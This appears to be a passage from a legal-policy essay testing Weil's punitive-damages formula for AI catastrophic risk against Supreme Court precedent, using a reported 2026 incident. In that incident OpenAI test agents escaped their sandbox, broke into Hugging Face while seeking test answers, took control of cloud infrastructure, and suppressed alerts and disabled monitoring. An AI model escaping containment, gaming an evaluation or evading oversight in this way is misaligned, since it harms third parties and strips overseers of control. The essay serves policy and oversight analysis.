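Curtis Campbell caused a fatal crash in Utah while trying to overtake six vans. His insurer, State Farm, could have settled the claims against him for $50,000. Instead, State Farm went to trial against the advice of one of its own investigators, and assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe. The jury returned a verdict of $185,849 against him. State Farm at first refused to pay more than the policy limit, and its lawyer suggested that the couple might want to put for-sale signs on their property. State Farm eventually paid the whole sum, but the Campbells sued over how it had treated them. The Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages.

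In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the punitive award by six votes to three. The majority said that few awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The limit might be as low as one to one if the compensatory damages were already substantial, but a higher ratio might be acceptable when an especially bad act had caused only a small economic loss.

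The Utah Supreme Court had defended the $145 million award partly on the ground that State Farm's secretive conduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier rests on the same reasoning and would have produced total damages of $50 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court majority thought the Utah court's justifications had no bearing on whether the award was reasonable or proportionate to the harm. The Utah court then reduced the award to about $9 million, nine times the compensatory damages.

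Six months after the State Farm decision, Judge Richard Posner, who put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion in a 2004 book, wrote an opinion much more favourable to the multiplier. *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003) concerned a Chicago motel that refused an exterminator's offer to spray the whole building for $500 and kept renting out rooms it knew had bedbugs. Two guests won $5,000 each in compensatory damages and $186,000 each in punitive damages, and Posner's court upheld the awards, a ratio of 37 to 1. He reasoned that most guests with bedbug bites will never sue, so a motel that pays only those who do can profit from the infestation. Limiting punitive damages to nine times the $5,000 might also leave too little money at stake for anyone to sue a company willing to spend heavily on its defence.

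*Mathias* is useful to Weil because a federal appeals court accepted deterrence as a reason for a high ratio, even after *State Farm*. But the motel had behaved recklessly, and Posner relied on the guests' small losses. At the *Mathias* ratio of 37 to 1, the patients in the clinical trial could collect about $1.9 billion in punitive damages, a little over 2 percent of the $80 billion that Weil's formula gives.

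Punitive awards can be large even within the ordinary limits. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system. That was less than five times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which was about $43 million.

### Strangers to the lawsuit

Jesse Williams smoked three packs of cigarettes a day, mostly Marlboros, and died of lung cancer. His widow sued the manufacturer, Philip Morris, for deceiving him about the danger. Her lawyer asked an Oregon jury to think about "how many other Jesse Williams" there had been in the state over 40 years. The jury awarded $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages.

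In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming "strangers to the litigation". Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, gave three reasons. Philip Morris could not defend itself against people who were not in court, for instance by showing that another smoker had known the risks. The jury would have to guess how many such people there were and how badly they had suffered. Breyer also found no authority for punishing a defendant that way.

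Breyer also dealt with *TXO*. He accepted that a court may consider potential harm, but said the earlier cases had meant "harm potentially caused the plaintiff". That reading undercuts most of Stevens's remark about other victims. A jury may still find conduct more reprehensible because it put the public at risk, and may award more for that reason.

Stevens, dissenting, wrote of this distinction that the "nuance eludes me". He thought that jurors who raise an award because the conduct was made worse by hurting other people are punishing the defendant for hurting those people. Justice Ginsburg, in a separate dissent, could not see what a jury was supposed to do with harm to others under the instruction Philip Morris had wanted. A commentary also titled *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* calls the distinction confusing and arguably contradictory.

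The Court sent the case back without deciding whether $79.5 million was too much. Oregon's highest court upheld the award again on other grounds, and in 2009 the justices dismissed Philip Morris's last appeal. The award, 97 times the compensatory damages, therefore stood, although the Court never approved the ratio.

| Case | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
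| *TXO* (1993) | $19,000 | $10 million | 526 to 1 | Upheld |
| *Gore* (1996) | $4,000 | $2 million | 500 to 1 | Struck down |
| *State Farm* (2003) | $1 million | $145 million | 145 to 1 | Struck down |
| *Mathias* (2003) | $5,000 per guest | $186,000 per guest | 37 to 1 | Upheld on appeal |
| *Williams* (2007) | $821,000 | $79.5 million | 97 to 1 | Sent back, later stood |
| Weil's formula, clinical trial | $50 million | $80 billion | 1,600 to 1 | |

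A nine-to-one limit would reduce the $80 billion to $450 million, less than 1 percent of the intended charge. If a court considered the patients' $50 million substantial and allowed only a one-to-one ratio, the punitive award would be $50 million. Insolvency would no longer be a problem, since $450 million is less than three days of OpenAI's revenue at the rate reported in September 2026. But most of the deterrence would also disappear. With a 10 percent chance of a near miss, the developer would expect to pay $45 million in punitive damages for a risk that Weil's formula prices at $80 billion.

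### Whether everyone's death can count as potential harm

The patients' lawyers would try to get the court to compare the award with the potential harm instead. If that harm includes the expected deaths of everyone on Earth, it equals the award, and the ratio is one to one.

Their best argument is that Breyer's reasons apply poorly to an extinction. The other smokers in Oregon could sue Philip Morris themselves, so the company risked paying twice for the same injuries. After an AI near miss, nobody outside the trial has an injury to sue over, and after an extinction nobody could sue at all. The developer also wouldn't lose any defences that depend on the individual victim, because hardly any of the eight billion people at risk had any say in the system's release. The number of potential victims and the severity of their injuries are unusually clear. The probability of the harm is harder to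 establish, but the developer's experts could dispute it in front of the jury.

The developer's lawyers would start by quoting Breyer, who limited potential harm to harm to the plaintiff and made no exception for strangers who would never have a chance to sue. He also worried about juries speculating, and an estimate of the chance of extinction is much more speculative than a count of smokers who died in Oregon. A jury can consider the danger to everyone when deciding how badly the developer behaved. But Weil's formula goes further, because it would make the developer pay for the total expected losses of eight billion strangers.

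The developer has the better argument under current law. The point about double payment is a good reason for the Supreme Court to make an exception, but the existing opinion doesn't contain one, so a trial judge would have to read it into the opinion.

The patients could instead rely on the harm they themselves might have suffered, since an extinction would have killed them too. Suppose there are 500 of them, each with $100,000 in losses. At $10 million a life, their deaths would have been a $5 billion loss. Stevens did not discount Alliance's royalties by the chance that TXO's scheme would fail. A court that followed him and allowed punitive damages of nine times the potential harm could award up to $45 billion, more than half the amount the formula gives.

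That result probably wouldn't survive an appeal. The majority in *Gore* referred to the harm "likely to result" from the defendant's conduct, and extinction was not likely. If the court multiplied each patient's $10 million by one in a million, the potential harm would be $10 per patient, or $5,000 for all of them.

*Gore* also makes a suit in state court harder, because a state may punish only to protect its own people and economy. The table shows how much the size of the group matters, using populations of 39 million for California and 340 million for the United States.

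| Whose deaths count | Loss if they all died | Loss at one chance in a million |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 patients | $5 billion | $5,000 |
| Everyone in California | $390 trillion | $390 million |
| Everyone in the United States | $3.4 quadrillion | $3.4 billion |
| Everyone alive | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion |

A California court that counted only Californians would reach an award of $390 million. That is less than nine times the patients' losses, so it would satisfy the usual ratio, but *Williams* would still be an obstacle because almost none of those Californians are parties to the suit. The award would also charge the developer for only about one two-hundredth of the people it put at risk.

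### The requirement of malice or recklessness

The constitutional limits matter only if the patients qualify for punitive damages, which state law usually determines. Weil explained on AXRP that current law requires malice or recklessness, and that the judge decides whether punitive damages are available. When Gore sued, for instance, Alabama's statute required oppression, fraud, wantonness or malice.

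In the clinical trial, the AI system deceived the patients, but a court would consider the state of mind of the people who built and released it. They may have tested it thoroughly and found nothing wrong. The patients could argue that a company whose own leaders have warned about extinction was reckless to release the system. The company would reply that recklessness means ignoring a serious risk, and that nobody calls a one-in-a-million chance from a car or a medicine serious. A jury could reasonably find the risk serious because so many people were exposed to it, but the patients' lawyers couldn't count on that.

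Weil argues that punitive damages won't give developers enough reason to be cautious unless courts can award them even when no human acted maliciously or recklessly. Suppose two developers each create $80 billion of expected uncompensable harm. One ignores its safety team, while the other runs every test anyone has thought of and then releases its system. If the law requires recklessness, only the first has much reason to worry about punitive damages. Waiting six months for better tests would not reduce the second developer's punitive damages, even if the delay halved the risk and so prevented $40 billion of expected harm.

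A recklessness requirement also limits how much safety work punitive damages can encourage. Once a developer has done enough to avoid looking reckless, it expects to owe no punitive damages, so further safety work doesn't reduce them.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his article, Weil describes wider use of punitive damages as feasible if courts or legislatures act. He thinks courts are unlikely to drop the recklessness requirement themselves. Trout points out that dropping it would affect all of tort law. If a judge held that a careful AI developer could owe punitive damages, lawyers would soon cite the decision against careful hospitals and carmakers. The judge could try to confine the rule to activities that might cause more harm than anyone could pay for. That limit is sensible, but judges have no established test for it.

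### Punishing a careful developer

Some people would keep the requirement even if dropping it made developers act more safely, because they think punitive damages are for expressing blame. The Supreme Court has mostly taken this view. In *Gore*, it called reprehensibility perhaps the most important guidepost and quoted an 1852 decision under which such damages should reflect "the enormity of his offense". In *State Farm*, it told courts to presume that compensatory damages have made the plaintiff whole, and to award punitive damages only if the defendant's conduct was bad enough to need further punishment or deterrence. Justice Stevens took a broader view of punitive damages in *Williams*, but even he compared them to a criminal fine.

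On this view, a jury that awarded $80 billion against a careful developer would be condemning it for something it hadn't done. Punishment also fits awkwardly with Weil's purpose, which is to make a developer weigh a system's risks against its benefits and release it if the benefits are greater. A pollution tax works this way, since a factory that pays it and keeps operating has done nothing wrong, whereas a fine for assault is meant to stop people from assaulting each other, however much they would be willing to pay.

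This is a strong reason for judges not to extend punitive damages to careful developers, but a much weaker objection to charging them for the risk they create, because a legislature could impose the same charge under another name without any finding of blame.

### What a statute could fix

A legislature could remove the recklessness requirement fairly easily. West Virginia's traditional rule, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *TXO*, already allows punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and also "where legislative enactment authorizes it". Weil wants legislatures to announce strict liability and punitive damages before the first case in which they might apply. He thinks this notice could also answer the due-process objection.

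A statute that set out the formula would answer part of the objection. In 1996 the justices objected that nothing had warned BMW of a multimillion-dollar penalty. A developer that released a system after the statute passed couldn't claim it had no warning. Judges are also supposed to give "substantial deference" to a legislature's view of the right penalty, so a statute would help with the third guidepost too.

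A 1919 Supreme Court case offers more support. The Court upheld penalties of $75 per passenger against a railway that had overcharged each by 66 cents, about 114 times the overcharge. It reasoned that a legislature could match the penalty to the public wrong rather than to the passenger's loss. Weil likewise wants developers to pay for the public wrong. But Arkansas had set a range of $50 to $300 in advance, whereas under Weil's formula a jury would choose the amount afterwards, and reasonable estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand.

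A careful developer would cite a 1915 case in which the Court threw out $6,300 in penalties against a telephone company. The company had acted in good faith, had not been reckless and had no way to test its policy in court beforehand. A clear statute would weaken the comparison, because a developer that knew what it might owe could decide not to release the system.

Advance notice does not solve the problem of punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. *Williams* rests partly on notice, but also on the defendant's right to answer each accusation and on the danger of speculation, and a warning in a statute addresses neither. A state statute would also conflict with *Gore*'s rule that a state may punish only to protect its own people, which covers fines as well as punitive damages. Congress would not face that limit because it can legislate for the whole country.

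Weil's plan to pay part of the money into an AI safety fund could also raise a question under the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the ban did not apply to punitive damages that went entirely to a private plaintiff. If a government fund received most of an $80 billion award, the developer could argue that the award was a fine.

Hanson's formula might do better in court than Weil's in one respect, because it multiplies the harm to the actual victims and the jury never has to add up losses to people outside the case. It would still need an exception to the usual ratios of punitive to compensatory damages, because with Hanson's multiplier set at 3, an incident that met four of his eight conditions would cost the developer at least 81 times the harm it did.

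## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 as a test case

No court has had to decide whether the Constitution allows punitive damages for a catastrophe that never happened. An incident in July 2026 might have raised the question. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own by running software) escaped a test environment at OpenAI, which was testing them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

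### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could find and exploit security flaws. The research model did most of the hacking. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran them in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents got online on 8 July. They found Hugging Face users' login credentials already exposed on the internet, and used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its systems between 11 and 13 July. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

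The agents were trying to do well on the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Hugging Face thought the agent was looking for the test's answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be working out how the test would score them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis in August, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

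The trouble had started in May, when agents in other training runs began leaving each other messages on a shared software service, and some used it to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service. It shut the service down, fixed some of the flaws and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back online the next day.

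### A victim that did not sue

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded that OpenAI provide complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build better defences. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by 27 July.

Delangue told CNN that he didn't want to go to court, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's summary of the interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He said that Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers, and that it was having good talks with OpenAI.

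Hugging Face had a plausible claim. California's computer crime statute lets the owner of a hacked system sue for its losses, including the cost of checking what the intruder did. It also allows punitive damages for oppression, fraud or malice. But proving malice would be hard because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack, so Hugging Face could probably count on recovering only its own costs. A few million dollars would be a poor return on years of litigation against a company it wanted to work with.

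In September Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. A sale of the company doesn't extinguish its legal claims, and Nvidia can afford to litigate them. But Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and sells it chips, so it has even less reason to sue than Delangue did. No suit by Hugging Face was publicly known by mid-November.

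If Hugging Face never sues, no jury will calculate its punitive damages, whatever formula the law provides. A settlement under current law would hardly reflect the danger to anyone else, because OpenAI would have no reason to offer much more than Hugging Face could win at trial, which is mostly compensation for its own losses.

If Hugging Face could win billions under Weil's rule, its owners would almost certainly want it to sue, and OpenAI would have to offer billions to settle. Hugging Face's reluctance to sue is therefore partly a result of current law.

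His idea of paying some of the money into a safety fund would bring the problem back. Suppose Hugging Face were certain to win $40 billion in punitive damages and could keep 10 percent. It would receive $4 billion and the fund $36 billion. If OpenAI instead settled privately for $5 billion, Hugging Face would get $1 billion more, OpenAI would save $35 billion, and the fund would get nothing. Oregon has had a small version of this problem, because the state takes 70 percent of punitive awards. In 2010 its highest court held that the parties could settle without the state's consent even after the jury's verdict, as long as the judge had not entered judgment. A legislature could fix this by giving the fund a share of settlements too, or by letting the state bring the claim.

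### Who sued instead

The first reported suit over the breach came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York nonprofit. It sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The nonprofit claims standing because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, but isn't asking for damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

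Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI and Sam Altman on 24 August (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Iowa's attorney general led a group of 15 states that demanded information from OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating several AI developers.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered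 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

California doesn't need Hugging Face's cooperation to sue, which gets around the missing plaintiff. But the money it wants has little to do with the size of the risk. Bonta is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation:

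| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action that Hugging Face reconstructed | 17,600 | $88 million |

If the court instead counted every consumer whom OpenAI misled about safety, the number of violations could be much larger. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. To reach the $80 billion that Weil's formula gives for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, the court would have to find 16 million violations. That might be possible with a product as popular as ChatGPT, but the penalty would depend on how many people OpenAI had misled. Two developers with equally popular products and equally misleading statements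 could owe the same amount even if one had taken a thousand times the risk.

### Putting numbers into Weil's formula

If Hugging Face had sued under Weil's rule, the jury would have needed Hugging Face's loss, the total compensable harm, the elasticities and *N*.

Hugging Face's loss is the easiest to estimate. The company has not published a figure, but it could add up its employees' time, the bills from outside specialists and the cost of replacing credentials and rebuilding systems. The stolen code and data would be harder to value. The $100 million of computing power wouldn't be a good measure of the loss, since Delangue wanted it to help other people defend themselves. The breach doesn't seem to have ruined the business, given what Nvidia agreed to pay two months later.

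The total compensable harm depends on which of OpenAI's decisions the jury is judging. If it is the decision to resume testing on 7 July, the other victims would include a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose computing environment the agents used as a base, and a user of another online service, whose account they used to store files. OpenAI believes the agents did little harm there. JFrog, which makes the software the agents exploited, also had to fix the flaws they found.

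A jury judging how OpenAI trained and tested its models all year would have to count many more incidents. California's complaint describes intrusions involving the Wikimedia Foundation, the RubyGems software repository and Australian government websites. OpenAI and the victims have the records needed to estimate the losses from these intrusions, and a judge could order them to hand over the relevant ones. But counting these incidents would also change *N*, because a year of testing creates more risk than one week.

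The jury would also have to decide how likely a near miss was beforehand. In the clinical-trial example, the chance was 10 percent, and using the expected harm made the award ten times as large. The increase would be much smaller here. When the tests resumed, OpenAI's staff had just watched agents take over a shared service, so a jury could easily decide that another escape was more likely than not. If the chance was 50 percent, the award would only double.

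Elasticity is harder to estimate. Moving the test machines to a network with no route to the internet would have prevented this breach. It would also help against a future system that tried to escape during testing, but not against one that behaved well in tests and became dangerous once customers were using it. Training models to respect limits even when breaking them would improve their scores might help in both cases, but nobody knows how to do that reliably. Weil would consider the most cost-effective precaution, which for this breach was probably better isolation, so the elasticity could be lower than readers of the alarming headlines might expect. Security engineers could give a rough estimate for escapes during testing, but estimating the effect on all catastrophic risk would require much more guesswork.

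No estimate of *N* appears to be public. The breach would give Weil's experts unusually good evidence on some points, because the agents discovered new security flaws, worked together in the hundreds and ignored the limits of their task. But they were trying to pass a test, so their willingness to steal a dataset is weak evidence of whether they would have attacked a power grid, and even weaker evidence of whether they would have killed everyone.

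Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million, all the victims together lost $10 million, and their injuries had the same elasticity. If we use the harm that actually occurred, for simplicity, the formula gives Hugging Face half of *N*.

| Catastrophe the jury considers | Chance | *N* | Hugging Face's punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1 trillion infrastructure failure | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $5 million |
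| Extinction | 1 in 100 million | $800 million | $400 million |
| Extinction | 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $40 billion |

These probabilities are illustrative. OpenAI could pay the award in the first row with a few hours' revenue, while the award in the last row is about three times what Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face. An estimate of Hugging Face's own loss might be off by a factor of two, but the choice of catastrophe changes the award by a factor of 8,000.

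METR and Redwood Research would be natural expert witnesses, since they have already studied what the agents did. But they would need to look outside the week OpenAI gave them, because what a reasonable person would have expected on 7 July depends largely on what had happened in May and June.

### The chatbot death suits

People with much more serious injuries have been suing AI companies. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. That October she sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida, seeking both compensatory and punitive damages. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead. The parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms in January 2026, so no jury decided what the companies should pay.

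Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over ChatGPT's part in his death. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that they blame ChatGPT's defective design and lack of warnings, and rely on negligence and strict liability. They are also suing for wrongful death and under the same unfair competition law that Bonta is using. They want punitive damages, which California allows in a claim by the victim's estate but not in a wrongful-death claim.

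Other plaintiffs have made similar complaints against OpenAI. A woman suing as Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. British Columbia is suing over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). At least eight American states have sued over harm from ChatGPT. Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, also names Altman personally and seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

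| Case | Who is suing | Money sought | Result by mid-November 2026 | Main failing alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | The victim's mother | Compensatory and punitive damages | Settled | The chatbot drew a child into a harmful relationship |
| *Raine* | The victim's parents | Compensatory and punitive damages | No verdict reported | ChatGPT encouraged a suicide |
| Florida | The state | Damages, penalties and profits | No judgment reported | ChatGPT was unsafe, and OpenAI misled the public about it |
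| New York nonprofit | The nonprofit | None | No judgment reported | Agents broke into other people's computers |
| California | The state | Penalties and profits | No judgment reported | OpenAI failed to contain and monitor its agents |

The suits with the clearest injuries are the least connected to extinction. A company could prevent many deaths like Adam Raine's by checking users' ages, ending conversations about suicide or alerting a parent. These precautions are worth taking, but they would do almost nothing to stop a more capable system from escaping its developer's control. On Weil's approach, their elasticity would be close to zero.

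Some of the allegations are more closely connected to catastrophic risk. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release a model before Google's competing one. Longer testing might have prevented their son's death, and a habit of rushing tests could matter a great deal with a more dangerous system. A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear, against its developer's intentions, is also mildly misaligned. If a jury treated longer testing as the relevant precaution, the elasticity could be substantial. The same death could therefore add almost nothing or a great deal to the award, depending on which failing the plaintiffs' lawyers emphasised.

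That would give lawyers an odd incentive to find an expert who could connect a child's case to human extinction. The grieving family's punitive damages could depend mostly on that connection, even though their compensation depends on what happened to their child.

The families have suffered losses that courts know how to compensate, but most of the failings that caused those losses have little to do with catastrophe. The breach had much more to do with loss of control, but the company that suffered it doesn't want to sue.

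### Dangerous systems that give no warning

Weil concedes that his plan depends on near misses coming before catastrophes. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that near misses are common, at least for now. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, though many of these incidents may have harmed nobody. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in July. OpenAI's agents fit Weil's description of a system that gets caught because it has only a short-term goal.

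But these incidents involved systems that people caught. A system that successfully hid its intentions wouldn't appear in the count. There are also signs that catching agents is getting harder. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research that found more capable models were harder to supervise.

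Weil's plan can work even when a near miss is unlikely, as long as the developer can pay the award. The developer in the table below can pay at most $100 billion and runs a one-in-10-million risk of extinction, so *N* is $8 billion. Each award is *N* divided by the chance of a near miss.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | What the developer can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $8.9 billion | $8 billion |
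| 10% | $80 billion | $8 billion |
| 1% | $800 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $8 trillion | $100 million |

Weil's rule works for this developer as long as the chance of a near miss is at least 8 percent. Below that, the developer can't pay the full award and the incentive weakens quickly. The chance would be well above 8 percent for a developer whose systems behaved like OpenAI's agents, but it could be far lower for one whose system carefully avoided notice. The second system might well be more dangerous, yet its developer would have less to fear from the rule.

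Many near misses also leave no one who could sue. On 19 July, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face, agents using a different OpenAI model took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. For anyone worried about AI systems escaping human control, this is at least as alarming as the theft of some datasets. But OpenAI was the main victim, and it can't sue itself. On 20 September, another agent got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for about two more hours, according to California. It is hard to say who could have claimed damages for that incident either.

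Hanson's formula would do no better with these incidents unless the law let somebody sue without an injury. Its minimum charge doesn't depend on the harm, so it could apply to an incident that injured nobody. A state could collect the charge as a fine, since Bonta's suit shows that a state can already sue over unsafe testing without a private victim.

### Hiding near misses

Developers usually know more about their near misses than anyone else. California says that when it sued OpenAI, the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control but had told state investigators about more than 80. The gap doesn't prove a cover-up, since OpenAI may have thought some of the others too minor to publish. But a victim can't sue OpenAI without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the attack.

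Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day. OpenAI had found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI might have disclosed its role under any liability rule, since Hugging Face might have traced the attack to that server anyway.

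Larger awards would give developers more reason to hide near misses. Suppose disclosing a near miss would cost a developer $40 billion, and there is a 50 percent chance of discovery if it stays quiet. If the award is the same either way, staying quiet saves the developer $20 billion on average. To remove that advantage, a court would have to charge at least $80 billion for a hidden near miss. If the chance of discovery were only 25 percent, the charge would have to be at least $160 billion, which a developer with $100 billion couldn't pay. Legislatures could instead threaten the executives responsible with prison and protect employees who report them.

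A developer can also suppress near misses by training its system to avoid only the misbehaviour that people would notice. Weil replies that the award would rise to cancel the saving, but this holds only while the developer can pay the larger award. In the table above, the developer can no longer pay it in full once the chance of a near miss falls below 8 percent. Cutting that chance from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would save the developer $900 million in expected payments without changing the risk of extinction.

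### Liability for what a developer knows

Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from looking for risks and from disclosing what they find. A worrying test result or an honest account written after an accident can become the plaintiff's best evidence.

The breach gives him some support. OpenAI published a detailed report that described the warnings it had missed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with those warnings the same day. The nonprofit's complaint in September quoted OpenAI's account of the test, and California's main allegation is that OpenAI should have acted on the earlier signs. A short, vague report would have given OpenAI's opponents less evidence to use. OpenAI also reported that its lawyers had retained the outside security experts who helped with the response. Companies often arrange investigations this way,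 partly because it may let them keep the experts' findings out of court.

Existing law can also give a company little reason to make sure that bad news reaches its leaders, because the law is more lenient when they are uninformed. In California, a corporation generally owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct or approved it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' message board in early July, although other employees had seen some of the activity. If that is true, it would be a useful defence to punitive damages.

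Weil's proposal has two partial answers. *N* would depend partly on what the developer should have known, so skipping a test wouldn't automatically reduce it. Liability would also be strict, so it wouldn't depend on what the developer knew, and a test result couldn't create new liability for compensatory damages.

A developer that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to find the causes it can fix. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system has a flaw that would lead to $1 billion in damages. A $20 million test would find the flaw, and a $50 million repair would remove it. Without the test, the developer's expected damages are $100 million. With it, the expected cost of testing and repair is $25 million. The test is worth doing even though a bad result might later be used as evidence in court.

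The incentive to test can reverse when nobody knows how to fix the problem. If a test showed that the chance of extinction was one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, *N* would rise from $80 billion to $8 trillion. A developer that planned to release the system anyway would be better off without the result, unless the jury could work out what the missing test would have shown. That would be difficult, especially if no other developer had tried that kind of test. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer could refuse to cover an untested system.

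Lawmakers could also protect some of what developers disclose. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes in the United States, and federal law bars the parties to a damages suit from using its accident report as evidence, though they can still use the investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for AI could let a developer explain frankly why its safeguards had failed, while plaintiffs kept access to the records of what the system did. But it would also take away evidence that Weil's jury would need, because a developer's frank explanation is often the best guide to what the developer should have known.

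## Paying in advance or together: indemnity fees, insurance and shared liability

Near-miss damages do nothing about a system that gives no warning before it causes a catastrophe. Developers could instead pay before any accident, or the whole industry could pay after one. Trout has proposed a fee on training AI models, and Weil would require insurance that increases with a model's capabilities. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) would make developers cover each other's unpaid damages.

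### A fee for each training run

Under Trout's proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program, a developer training a model above a certain size would pay the US government a fee for each training run. In return, the government would *indemnify* the developer, meaning it would cover the developer's liability for a disaster. Trout measures size by *effective compute*, the number of calculations in the training run multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms.

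To set the fee, a government agency would first estimate how bad various disasters would be. Experts would then be surveyed on how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause each disaster within a given period. The government would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps every year, and keep the fees fixed in between. Developers would have to take part in the survey before training a new frontier model.

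If the experts put the chance of extinction at one in a million, the fee would be $80 billion, the same as the expected harm in the clinical-trial example. If they put it at one in 100,000, the fee would be $800 billion. A damages award of that size would merely bankrupt a developer that couldn't pay it, but the fee would stop that developer from training the model.

The fee could easily be even higher. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5 percent. If 1,000 training runs shared that risk equally, the fee for each would be $4 trillion, nearly three times the valuation OpenAI was seeking in September 2026. A fee that high would effectively ban training, which would be a good result if the experts were right but otherwise a very expensive mistake.

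### Paying experts to be honest

Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004, to reward experts for their answers about extinction, since nobody could wait to see who was right. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 100 experts say whether the chance of a certain disaster is above one in a million. On average, they predict that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. The score for each answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. The last column shows the payment for each answer if the government pays $10,000 per point.

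| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
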